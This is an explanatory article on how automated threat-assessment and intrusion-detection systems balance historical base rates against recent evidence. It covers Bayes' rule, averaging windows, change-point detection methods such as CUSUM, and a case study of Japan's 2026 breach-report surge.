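# When Automated Threat Assessment Should Trust Recent Evidence over Historical Base Rates

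## Base rates, new evidence and opponents who change

Automated threat assessment uses software to estimate how likely an opponent is to be attacking or about to attack. The software compares observations (radar tracks, satellite pictures, intelligence reports, computer logs) with past cases and produces a score, a ranking or an alarm. It usually starts from how often attacks have happened before and adjusts for new evidence. The hard part is deciding how far to adjust, because an opponent can change its habits or fake a change.

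Strategic warning, the slowest form of threat assessment, is the attempt to notice that a state is preparing a major attack before the attack comes. SCSP and CETaS (2025), an American policy group and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, describe strategic surprise as an unforeseen event that an adversary often drives. To prevent it, analysts watch for indicators, which are observable signs, such as forward-deployed tanks, that may precede an attack. Using a machine to keep a running total of such signs is an old idea. Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, described in *A Theorem for Prediction* a mathematical model that the agency designed in 1967 to replay recent crises.

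Air and missile defence works in seconds. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that combines radar, video, satellite images and classified reports and issues "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The request describes existing tools as struggling to "keep threat models current", according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026).

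Intrusion detection looks for break-ins to computer systems in one of two ways. Signature detection compares activity with a list of known attacks. Anomaly detection learns a baseline, its current model of normal behaviour, and flags activity that departs from it.

Militaries now use such software widely. NATO's version of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the US company Palantir that combines sensor feeds and command data, reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to NATO (2026), and is accredited for the alliance's classified network. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported that everyone in Allied Command Operations, NATO's operational command, had access by late November. The US Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October (Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System,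 and What Does It Do?* puts the total number of users at roughly 80,000. Most of the uses CSIS describes involve finding and striking targets, though, rather than judging whether an attack is coming. A Ukrainian-NATO model comes closer to judging threats. It forecasts Russia's front-line drone attacks by drone type, area and time window, using past attacks and the weather. Vivdych (2026) reported in October that it was ready for the army to connect, in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks from past data*.

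### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a chosen set of past cases, called the reference class. For example, "attacks come on 1 day in 1,000" is a base rate whose reference class might be all days since 1990, only days of crisis, or only days on this border.

The choice can move the number enormously. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, went through 115 million alerts from four years at the security operations centre of a US supercomputing facility. About 0.01% of the alerts had to do with successful attacks. At least another 27% recorded attempts that failed, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had an innocent business explanation. So how often does an alert at this facility point to something hostile? One time in ten thousand, or more than one time in four, depending on whether a failed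 attempt counts. (This is one site with an unusually open network, and the researchers themselves call the data biased. The sensitivity to definitions would survive a better sample.)

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of new evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing, however alarming it looks. Such evidence is more common than one might expect. Zlotnick imagines a big power that has spent weeks threatening a small neighbour. When its troops move, everybody is most worried, but the only peaceful explanation left is heavy pressure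 short of invasion, which would also involve moving troops. The ratio is therefore close to 1.

Bayes' rule combines the two quantities. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so that 1 day in 1,000 becomes odds of 1 to 999:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In the CIA's trials, the analysts judged only the likelihood ratios. The machine multiplied the current odds by each new ratio and stored the result for the next item. The multiplication assumes that the items are independent evidence. Two reports of the same troop movement, each with a ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 4 if entered separately, so the CIA model treated several reports of one event as a single item.

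### The same alarm at two base rates

Suppose attacks occur on 1 day in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of days without an attack. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.95 divided by 0.01, or 95, which is strong evidence. But the odds of an attack were 1 to 999 before the alarm, so they are 95 to 999 after it, and the probability of an attack is only about 9%.

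Now let attacks become more frequent, 1 day in 50, and leave the detector alone. The old odds are 1 to 49, the new odds are 95 to 49, and the same alarm means an attack about 66% of the time. Counting over 100,000 days shows where the difference comes from:

| | Attacks on 1 day in 1,000 | Attacks on 1 day in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Days with an attack | 100 | 2,000 |
| Alarms on those days | 95 | 1,900 |
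| False alarms on quiet days | 999 | 980 |
| Chance that an alarm means an attack | 9% | 66% |
| Chance of an attack on a day with no alarm | 1 in 19,800 | 1 in 970 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but the number of real attacks rises. An alarm is as likely to be true as false when the base rate is 1 day in 96. The bottom row shows that, after the change, a day without an alarm is about as dangerous as an average day was before.

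The odds are far worse in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson considers a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of an attack. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and raises false alarms on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, only two thirds of its alarms are genuine. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) argues more generally that a small enough base rate can overwhelm any fixed likelihood ratio, and that treating a tiny false-alarm rate as proof is the prosecutor's fallacy.

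When the base rate is 1 in 1,000, an analyst who orders a mobilisation because the alarm is "95% accurate" will be wrong ten times out of eleven. This is a reason to take base rates seriously, but only if the 1 in 1,000 figure is still true.

### When the process changes

A base rate is a good guide only while the process behind it stays the same. A period when the process stays the same is called a regime, and the moment one regime ends and another begins is a change-point. In the example, the change-point is the day attacks went from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Nobody announces the change, and the detector's alarms look exactly as they did before.

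Drift, a related term from machine learning, is a change over time in the data a trained model receives or in what those data mean. If a company lets its staff work from home, for example, night logins from unfamiliar addresses become common, so the data change. What the data mean also changes, because such a login is then only weak evidence of a stolen password. In Bayes' rule, both the likelihood ratio and the base rate can therefore go out of date.

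The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how a base rate can fail when an opponent does something new. Before that year, the Soviet Union had never shipped strategic missiles to a foreign country. Brenner, who once headed US counterintelligence policy, writes in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that after 38 days without reconnaissance flights over Cuba, CIA analysts wrongly concluded from this record that the island had no offensive missiles. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make exactly this error.

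The CIA's replay of the case complicates that judgment a little. The model started in January 1962 with odds of ten to one against missiles. The year's evidence brought the odds to three to one against by mid-September, which agreed with the mistaken estimate the agency published at the time. Three weeks later they were even. The odds moved about as far in those three weeks as in the previous eight months, so even a model that started with long odds against missiles could show that something was happening. Two things weaken the result. The analysts chose their likelihood ratios in 1967, when they knew the outcome. The starting odds were also a guess, and if they had been a hundred to one against, the same evidence would have left the model at ten to one against in October. Zlotnick recognized that the starting odds largely determine the answer when there are few separate items of evidence,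 and expected this to be the case in intelligence work more often than not.

### Weather and opponents

Weather changes with the seasons and as the climate warms, but it does not react to forecasts, and forecasters know how to handle this kind of change. Brenner points out that carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain, whereas governments adjust to each other's moves. The Ukrainian-NATO drone model uses both weather data and data on attacks by Russian units, which can move their launches to other hours or areas if they learn, or merely suspect, that the defenders have found the pattern.

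An opponent who studies the detector can change the base rate and the likelihood ratio together, by attacking more often and switching to methods the detector tends to miss. A change in the weather would have no reason to combine the two. In the 1-in-1,000 example, the detector originally raises about four alarms a year, nearly all of them false. Suppose the opponent starts attacking twenty times as often, but with methods that the detector catches only 20% of the time. Attacks rise from roughly one every three years to about seven a year, while alarms rise only to about five a year. Someone who judged the threat by counting alarms would probably miss the increase in attacks.

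A system can therefore fail by holding to an outdated rate. Suppose attacks occur on 1 day in 1,000 for ten years, then on 1 day in 50 for a hundred days. The average over the whole record is about 1 in 660, which implies that about one alarm in eight signals an attack. At the current rate, two in three do. This error is hard to spot from a system's past performance. Zlotnick points out that in strategic warning the forecast of no change is nearly always right, and at 1 attack in 1,000 days, a system that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.9% of days. People make the same mistake, as Israel's military intelligence chief did in 1973 when he was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal. In intrusion detection, the mistake can come from exclusions, which maintainers write to stop a rule from alerting on activity they have found harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026)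 reports that these exclusions accumulate and persist.

The opposite failure is to react to noise or planted evidence. Suppose a system ignored the long record and estimated the rate from the last hundred days alone, while the true rate was still 1 in 1,000. About nine times in ten, those days would contain no attack. The estimated rate would be zero, and no alarm could raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. About one time in ten, they would contain at least one attack. The estimated rate would then be at least 1 in 100, and an alarm that should indicate a 9% chance of attack would indicate at least about 50%. These errors arise by chance, but an opponent can make them more likely. Axelsson lists among the weaknesses of anomaly detection that an attacker may teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Brenner counts systematically created false information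 among the most serious limits on prediction, one that AI is making worse. Giving recent days more weight corrects an outdated rate but also makes planted evidence more effective.

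## How much weight old data should get

Suppose drones crossed one stretch of border an average of twice a month for 120 months, then six times in each of the next three months. Any estimate of the current rate is a weighted average of those 123 monthly counts, and the common methods differ in how much weight they give each month.

### Four ways to average the record

Giving every month the same weight yields 258 crossings in 123 months, or 2.1 a month. Three months at triple the old rate have raised the estimate by 5%. If the higher rate lasts, the average will take almost ten more years to reach 4, halfway between the old and new rates.

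A sliding window averages the most recent months and ignores everything before them. Suppose a monthly rate averaged 2 for nine months and 6 for the next three. A three-month window gives 6, which is correct if the underlying rate has changed. A 12-month window gives 3 because it still includes nine months at the old rate.

Exponential discounting keeps every month but shrinks its weight by a constant factor γ (gamma), somewhere between 0 and 1, each time another month passes. The update needs only one stored number:

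new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × this month's count

With γ = 0.9 the estimate goes from 2 to 2.4, then 2.8, then 3.1. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted months that would give an average with the same random error. Le Roux (2019), in *Anytime Tail Averaging*, gives it as (1 + γ) / (1 − γ), which is 19 months for a γ of 0.9. (Some writers use 1 / (1 − γ) instead, here 10. That is the total weight of the discounted record, a different quantity.)

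The fourth method uses the old record as a prior, a starting estimate that new data revise, but first reduces its weight. The 240 crossings in 120 months become, say, 24 crossings in 12 months, which is the same rate with a tenth of the weight. Adding the 18 new crossings gives 42 in 15 months, or 2.8 a month. If the analyst cuts the old record to three months' worth instead, the estimate is 4 a month. Each new month moves the estimate toward that month's count by a fraction of the gap between them. The fraction is 1 / (new months so far + months in the prior), the same form as the learning rate in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, a study of how people track changing odds. The analyst also has to decide where "old" ends and "new" begins, which is easy in this example but often isn't.

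### What a short memory costs when nothing has changed

Methods that react faster to change have more random error. If crossings happen independently at a steady average rate of 2 a month, a single month's count has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1.4, and an average over k months has a standard deviation of 1.4 divided by the square root of k. The table shows this error beside each method's estimate after the three months at 6.

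| Method | Estimate after three months at 6 | Random error while the rate stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All months equally | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| Old record cut to 12 months' weight | 2.8 | 0.19 |
| 12-month window | 3.0 | 0.41 |
| Discounting by 0.9 a month | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Discounting by 0.85 a month | 3.5 | 0.40 |
| Old record cut to 3 months' weight | 4.0 | 0.41 |
| 3-month window | 6.0 | 0.82 |

An error of 0.82 is large for a rate of 2. Even when the true rate stays at 2, the three-month window shows a rate of 1 or lower, or 3 or higher, about 30% of the time.

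Three of the rows have nearly the same random error, about 0.4, but their estimates are 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, so the shape of the weights matters as well as the length of the memory. Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026), in *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching*, explain why for a process that switches between two known levels. They count an error whenever an average falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. The older half of an equal-weight window adds noise without helping to detect a switch. As switches become very rare, the best such window is wrong twice as often as the best possible method, and exponential discounting at most 1.39 times as often. Putting half the weight on a short recent block and spreading the other half thinly over a longer stretch comes close to the optimum, and the row that gives 4.0 is weighted roughly this way. The differences are smaller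 at more ordinary switching rates. In their calculations and simulations, windows were wrong 1.15 to 1.38 times as often as the optimum, and discounting 1.03 to 1.11 times.

Estimating the rate is harder than placing it on the right side of a midpoint, though. After a year at 6 a month, the 12-month window gives 6, while discounting by 0.9 gives only 4.9 because it still puts some weight on the months before the change. Le Roux saw the same weakness when averaging the successive guesses of an optimisation procedure, which start far from the answer and then settle. As the averages grew longer, the exponential one degraded faster than the equal-weight window.

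Even a cleverer method may not avoid the trade-off. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) studies a gambler who chooses repeatedly among slot machines whose payouts may change without notice. If the payouts never change, the best strategies' losses grow only with the logarithm of the number of plays. The paper proves that any strategy this good in unchanging conditions must have losses almost proportional to the number of plays when a payout does change.

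### Memory length in forecasts of real wars

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) includes a largely incidental test of how much history a forecast should use. The paper, from a conflict-forecasting project called the Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), scores simple benchmark forecasts of monthly battle deaths per country for each year from 2018 to 2023. The score measures how far the forecast range of outcomes lies from what happened, so lower is better. Forecasts based on the country's last 12 months scored 49 on average, while forecasts that repeated the last observed month scored 158. Forecasts drawn from 20 years of history across all countries scored 56, about the same as forecasting zero deaths everywhere.

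The 12-month forecast beat the other two in five of the six years. The last-month forecast did respectably until 2023, when it scored 679 against roughly 50 for the others. It had used the October 2022 death toll as its prediction for all of 2023. The error probably came from the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which was extremely deadly in autumn 2022 and stopped with a truce that November.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) reports the same kind of comparison at finer resolution, for map squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East, and finds a different result. Forecasts based on 12 months of a square's own history beat those based on 240 months in 2020 and 2021 but lost in the other four years. The 240-month forecast was nearly identical to forecasting zero, since almost every square is quiet in almost every month. A third benchmark, which pooled the last 12 months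 of the square and its neighbours, did better than the square's own 12 months in all six years. Pooling reduces noise without using older data, which isn't possible in the single-border example, but it works only if the neighbours change regime together.

The same paper's forecasting system chooses which of several models to use in each region based on their past performance. Using three years of data led to better choices than using one or two, and extending the period to five years brought no meaningful improvement.

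### Letting the data choose the window

If the best window length varies by place and year, a fixed length will often be wrong. A short window discards useful observations, and a long one retains misleading ones. According to *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025), no choice of window attains the best rate available in the gambler's problem, even when at most one change occurs.

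An algorithm can instead lengthen the window step by step. Going further back reduces statistical error, which comes from having too few data, but may add drift error, which comes from using data that no longer apply. Earlier methods usually assumed a known limit on the drift. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) showed how to balance the two errors without that assumption, and *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) refined the method for data that fall into distinct categories. The algorithm tests each longer window. As long as the windows pass, the estimate's error stays within a constant factor of the error from the best window tried so far. When a window fails, some real drift has occurred, and older samples cannot improve the estimate much. In the border example, the last 3, 6 and 12 months average 6, 4 and 3,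 and the test would have to determine whether chance could explain those differences.

### Mixing an old rate and a new one

The other approach makes the question of change explicit. Let p be the probability that a new regime has begun. The estimate is then

(1 − p) × old rate + p × new rate

Two quantities determine p. One is the hazard rate, the probability per month that a new regime begins. The other is the likelihood ratio of this month's count, comparing the new regime with the old one. For a change that happens once and is equally likely to come in any month (a standard model, which the mathematician Albert Shiryaev introduced), the update is:

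new odds of a change = likelihood ratio × (old odds + hazard rate) / (1 − hazard rate)

The bracket adds the chance that the change came this month to the odds that it had already come. A month with 6 crossings is 13 times more probable at a rate of 6 than at a rate of 2. Starting from certainty that the old regime still holds, three such months produce the following values of p:

| Hazard rate per month | p after 1 month | p after 2 months | p after 3 months | Mixed rate after 3 months |
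|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 60% | 96% | 99.7% | 6.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 66% | 96% | 5.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% | 16% | 72% | 4.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 2.8 |

In the second row, the mixed estimate after one month is 2.5, close to the 2.4 from discounting by 0.9. This caution is sensible because even at the old rate, a month with 6 or more crossings happens about once in five years. If the next month has 2 crossings, p falls back to about 2%, and if it has 6 again, the estimate jumps to 4.6, whereas a fixed average cannot respond in both ways.

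*Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, a neuroscience paper on how people learn when conditions change, expresses the same idea as a variable learning rate. Its model moves the estimate towards each new observation by a weight of p + (1 − p) × τ, where τ (tau) is the model's remaining uncertainty about the current regime relative to the noise. When p is near 1, the newest observation nearly replaces the old estimate. When p is near 0 and the regime is old, the weight is small and the model behaves like a long average. If the weight is held constant, the model reduces to exponential discounting.

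The border calculation makes the method look better than it is, because it assumes that any new rate must be 6 crossings a month. Normally nobody knows the new rate in advance. If it could equally well lie anywhere between 0 and 12, the likelihood ratio for the three months together drops from about 2,400 to about 700. That is still strong evidence, but the estimate of the new rate rests on only three months of data and could easily be off by 1.4 in either direction. At p = 50%, the blended estimate is 4 crossings a month, which is not the rate of either regime, so a system should report p and the two rates along with the blend.

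### Where the hazard rate comes from

A hazard rate is itself a base rate, the rate at which past regimes ended. If the dates of those changes are known, the estimate is the number of changes divided by the number of months. Usually the dates are uncertain too. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010) solved this in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* by keeping a probability for every combination of the number of changes so far and the length of the present regime. Each possible number of changes implies a hazard rate, and the method averages over these rates as data arrive. Learning the hazard rate in turn helps to locate the changes. A further version lets the hazard rate vary over time.

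Pambukyan and Nersisyan note that the accuracy of the method's estimated switch rate depends on the number of switches in the record, not on the record's length. The relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of that number, so it is 10% after a hundred switches and 50% after four. Collecting data daily instead of monthly does not improve the estimate.

Many opponents have changed course once or never. A record of 120 months with no change is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any hazard rate from zero to about 1 in 40 a month. Across that range, p after the three busy months in the border example could be anywhere from zero, if the hazard rate is exactly zero, to 99%. With one change in 120 months, the plausible range runs from one change every 22 months to about one every 390 years. With so few changes on record, the hazard rate in the formula mostly reflects what the analyst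 assumed beforehand, as the starting odds did in the CIA's replay of the Cuban missile crisis.

An analyst might use a rate from other states in similar crises, but that brings back the problem of choosing a reference class. The formula also assumes that a change is equally likely every month, but opponents choose when to act, as Moscow did when it shipped missiles to Cuba.

How much it matters that we don't know the hazard rate depends on how large the change is. When each month of evidence multiplies the odds by 13, making the hazard rate ten times smaller delays the conclusion by only about one month, as the table shows. If the rate had instead risen from 2 to 3, a month with 3 crossings would multiply the odds by only 1.24, and the same tenfold difference would take almost eleven months of evidence to overcome. Evidence of a dramatic change can therefore outweigh a bad guess about the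 hazard rate quickly, while evidence of a gradual escalation may take a long time to do so.

### What sets the right length

A window can give wrong answers for a while after each regime change. A 12-month window needs six months of new data before its average passes the midpoint between the old rate and the new one. Pambukyan and Nersisyan proved the general result for two regimes. When a switch falls inside the window, the answer is wrong with probability exactly one half, averaged over all the switch's possible positions and both directions. The share of time the answer is wrong because of switches is therefore roughly the switch rate times half the window length. Error from noise falls as the window grows, so the best length minimises the sum of the two errors.

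Their rule, applied roughly to the border, gives a window of about 6 months for telling a rate of 6 from a rate of 2, with a switch every 100 months on average. If switches come every 1,000 months, the best window is about 10 months. If they come every 100 months but the new rate is only 3, it is about 20. The best window length therefore depends strongly on the noise relative to the size of the change, but only logarithmically on the switch rate. That is why misjudging the switch rate by a factor of two raised the error by at most 24% in their calculations when switches were rare. They call underestimating it the safer mistake because it lengthens the window, but their measure weights missed escalations and false alarms equally, which a border command probably would not. Real regimes may also come in bursts, some short and some very long. In their simulation of that case, the best window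 was 19 steps, while the rule gave 14.

The gambler's problem gives a different formula. Garivier and Moulines bound the losses from discounting by two terms, one that grows as the memory gets shorter and one that grows with the number of changes times the memory length. The best balance between them is a memory proportional to the square root of the average time between changes, so if payouts change four times as often, the memory should be half as long. The dependence is stronger here because a gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, and a gambler with a short memory must keep playing the bad machines to recheck them. A border radar collects its data whether or not anyone uses them, whereas a reconnaissance aircraft that can watch only one place at a time is in a position closer to the gambler's. In both problems the right memory length depends on how often the process changes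 and how noisy the data are.

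## Detecting that a change has happened

The mixing formula gives the probability that a new regime has begun, but the analyst still has to decide when that probability is high enough to act on. A change-point detector automates this decision by determining after each observation whether to raise an alarm. Designers judge a detector by its false-alarm interval, the average time it runs before raising an alarm when no change has occurred, and its detection delay, the average time between a change and the alarm. A more sensitive setting shortens the delay but makes false alarms more frequent.

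Breach reports in Japan in 2026 provide a test case. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, requires companies to report a personal data breach within three to five days of discovering it. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article, the commission received fewer than 200 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in each month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Two hundred a month is about 6.6 a day, which the calculations below use as the normal rate.

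### Adding up the evidence

The simplest detector, the Shewhart chart from factory quality control, checks one day at a time and raises an alarm when that day's count is improbable enough under the old regime. If reports arrive independently at 6.6 a day, 16 or more come in on about one day in 740. A chart with its limit at 16 would detect a doubling to 13.2 a day after about 4 days on average, but a rise to 8 a day would take it about 120 days. It is slow to detect small rises because it uses only the current day's count and can't combine evidence from many slightly busy days. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this information loss in their survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*.

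CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps the information. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Each day receives a score, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio of its count, new regime against old. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, as Bayes' rule does. The detector keeps a running total that never goes below zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's score)

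When the sum reaches a threshold, the alarm sounds. For a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2, the score works out at 0.693 × reports − 6.6, so a day with ten or more reports raises the sum and a quieter day lowers it. A threshold of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 days. In this invented week the rate doubles on day 4:

| Day | Reports | Score | CUSUM sum | Shiryaev-Roberts total |
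|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −1.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 11 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 5 | −3.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 (rate doubles) | 12 | +1.7 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 14 | +3.1 | 4.8 | 170 |
| 6 | 13 | +2.4 | 7.2 (alarm) | 1,900 (alarm) |

The reset at zero keeps a long quiet period from delaying detection. In normal times the scores average about −2 a day, so without the reset the sum would stand near −740 after a quiet year. If the rate then doubled, the sum would take about 290 days to return to zero. The reset also dates the change, because the last day on which the sum was zero is the best estimate of when the old rate ended (here, day 3). An analyst can then estimate the new rate from the days since, but that estimate tends to run high because the alarm is most likely to sound after an unusually busy run of days.

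The last column of the table belongs to the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. CUSUM keeps only the starting day that the data support best. Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting day, which takes one line:

new total = (1 + old total) × today's likelihood ratio

The alarm sounds when the total reaches the desired false-alarm interval, here 1,000. The Shiryaev-Roberts total follows from the earlier update for the odds of a change. It is the limit of those odds divided by the hazard rate, as the hazard rate approaches zero. It therefore suits a user who cannot specify a hazard rate.

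### The price of fewer false alarms

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how the detection delay depends on the false-alarm interval. Write γ for the interval (it has nothing to do with the discount factor that shared the letter earlier). When γ is large, the smallest achievable delay is approximately

delay = log(γ) / D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new regime and the old one. It is the average score of a day after the change, which measures how much evidence a typical day supplies. For a doubling, D is 2.55, so a typical day multiplies the odds of a change by about 13. For a rise to 8 a day, D is 0.139, and a typical day multiplies the odds by only 1.15. The numerator, log(γ), is the amount of evidence the detector must collect, an amount that chance alone would produce only about once in γ days.

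Lorden's formula is a limit for very long intervals. At 1,000 days it is too pessimistic about small changes. The standard approximation for a CUSUM with threshold h keeps more terms:

interval = (e^h − h − 1) / D′ and delay = (h − 1 + e^−h) / D

where D′ is the average daily evidence against a change while the old regime lasts. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, proved that classical expressions of this kind become exact as the interval grows and the change shrinks, under conditions they checked for two standard families of data. The table compares the two calculations for a false-alarm interval of 1,000 days.

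| New rate (old rate 6.6 a day) | Evidence per day, D | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by the fuller approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 2.55 | 2.7 days | 2.6 days |
| 10 | 0.76 | 9 days | 7 days |
| 8 | 0.139 | 50 days | 28 days |
| 7.3 | 0.036 | 193 days | 75 days |

A doubling takes about 3 days to detect by either method. The delay depends weakly on the false-alarm interval and strongly on the size of the change. Lengthening the interval from 1,000 days to a million only doubles Lorden's delay. Halving the rise, from 1.4 extra reports a day to 0.7, makes the delay nearly four times as long, because for small changes D shrinks with the square of the change. A command that wants faster warning will therefore gain little by tolerating slightly more false alarms. Cleaner data, or an indicator that changes more before an attack, would help more.

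A single example can mislead. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with simulated data whose average shifts from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, against random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2, the alarm sounds 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it sounds falsely at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was lucky. By the approximation above, a threshold of 2 gives an average delay of about 230 observations and a false alarm about every 880, while a threshold of 1 gives about 70 and 140. At thresholds this low, the delay is a large fraction of the interval between false alarms. Raising the threshold to 6.9 would increase the delay to about 1,200 observations but the interval to about 197,000.

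CUSUM's reputation rests on a theorem by George Moustakides, which shows that for independent observations and two known regimes, no other procedure with the same false-alarm interval, γ, has a shorter worst-case average delay. The worst case is taken over both the time of the change and the data before it, such as a quiet spell that has left the sum at zero. The theorem assumes that the new regime is fixed in advance. Ramtin and colleagues show that an opponent who knows γ can choose a change so slight that the delay grows in proportion to γ rather than to its logarithm.

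### Tracking the age of the present regime

CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts both need to know the new rate beforehand. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid this by tracking the run length, the number of observations since the last change-point. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, along with a separate estimate of the rate for each one, based only on the data since that run began. When a new count arrives, it works through these steps:

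1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new count was, given that run's own estimate.
2. Multiply the run's old probability by that figure and by (1 − hazard rate). This is the growth probability, and the run becomes one observation older.
3. Repeat the multiplication with the hazard rate itself as the last factor, and add up the results over all runs. This is the reset probability, the weight on a run length of zero.
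4. Divide every weight by the total, so that they sum to 1, and update each run's estimate.

The reset probability is a poor alarm. Steps 2 and 3 use the same likelihoods, so with a constant hazard rate the probability of run length zero equals the hazard rate, whatever the data. Evidence of a change appears over the next few observations, as the new run predicts them better than the old one. An alarm should therefore use the combined probability of all the short runs, as *BLAST* (2025) does in a version of the method for image data.

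This example uses days 4 to 6 of the table again. It assumes that a long record has fixed the old rate at 6.6, that the hazard rate is 1 in 100 a day, and that any new rate from 0 to 40 is equally likely. If the algorithm gave the old run a 100% probability of continuing on day 3, the probability that a new run has begun since is about 1% after day 4, 20% after day 5 and 70% after day 6. A fourth busy day, with 14 reports, raises it to 98%. Not knowing the new rate delays detection by about a day. With a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability after day 6 is only 18%. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) therefore describes the hazard rate as, in effect, a sensitivity control. Estimating it is as hard here as it was for the mixing formula. *BLAST* suggests a constant rate by default, and a carefully chosen function when there is real knowledge of how long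 regimes last.

One of Adams and MacKay's test cases resembles threat data because its events are rare and deadly. They counted, by week, the British coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962, and set the hazard rate at 1 in 1,000 weeks. Their chart of run-length probabilities also marks the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887, so readers can compare the date of the law with changes in the probabilities. The algorithm can only date a change, because it has no information about laws, mines or anything else that might have caused one.

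### The October alarm in Japan

The real jump was far larger than any in the worked example. October averaged 52 reports a day, and a day at that level would have added about 29 to a CUSUM tuned to detect a doubling, where the alarm threshold was 6.9. Twenty reports in one day would have triggered the alarm, so it would almost certainly have sounded on 1 October.

It would probably have sounded earlier, in fact. The commission's own table, 個人情報保護委員会's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), gives 166, 163 and 185 reports for April, May and June, followed by 212, 235 and 303 for July, August and September. September's rate was about 10 a day, and at that rate the same detector needs about 11 days on average. The answer also depends on what counts as normal. *Double Trouble* puts the total for the whole of the previous fiscal year at 1,256, or 3.4 a day. Spring 2026, the quiet period in this example,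 was already running 64% above that, and a detector that started from the 2025 rate would probably have sounded in April. (All of this assumes that reports within a month were spread evenly and arrived independently, which is doubtful.)

The alarm would have shown that reports were arriving faster, but not why. There may have been more attackers, or the same attackers may have had better tools. *Double Trouble* says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Or one intrusion may have produced many reports, since companies store data with outside suppliers, and an attack on a supplier can oblige all its customers to report. In October, for instance, Japan's Digital Agency announced a possible leak of personal data through Studio, a company whose service it used for part of its website operations, according to INTERNET Watch's *デジタル庁、Studio株式会社で発生した不正アクセスの影響による個人情報漏えいの可能性を発表* (2026). (The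 commission's count leaves out government bodies, so it would not include this case.) *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes an attack on 13 November on KARTE, an information service run by Plaid, that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed its own report, that one attack produced more reports than the 2,094 the commission had received from April to mid-October.

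Some events may also have been counted twice. According to a footnote to the commission's table, when a company has contracted out its data handling, both the company and the contractor may report the same event. The figures are also preliminary. In October, 197 of the 830 reports listed the number of people affected as unknown, compared with 57 of 303 in September and 5 of 166 in April. This would fit customers reporting a breach because a supplier told them about it, before they knew how many people were affected. It would equally fit many new breaches that nobody had had time to investigate.

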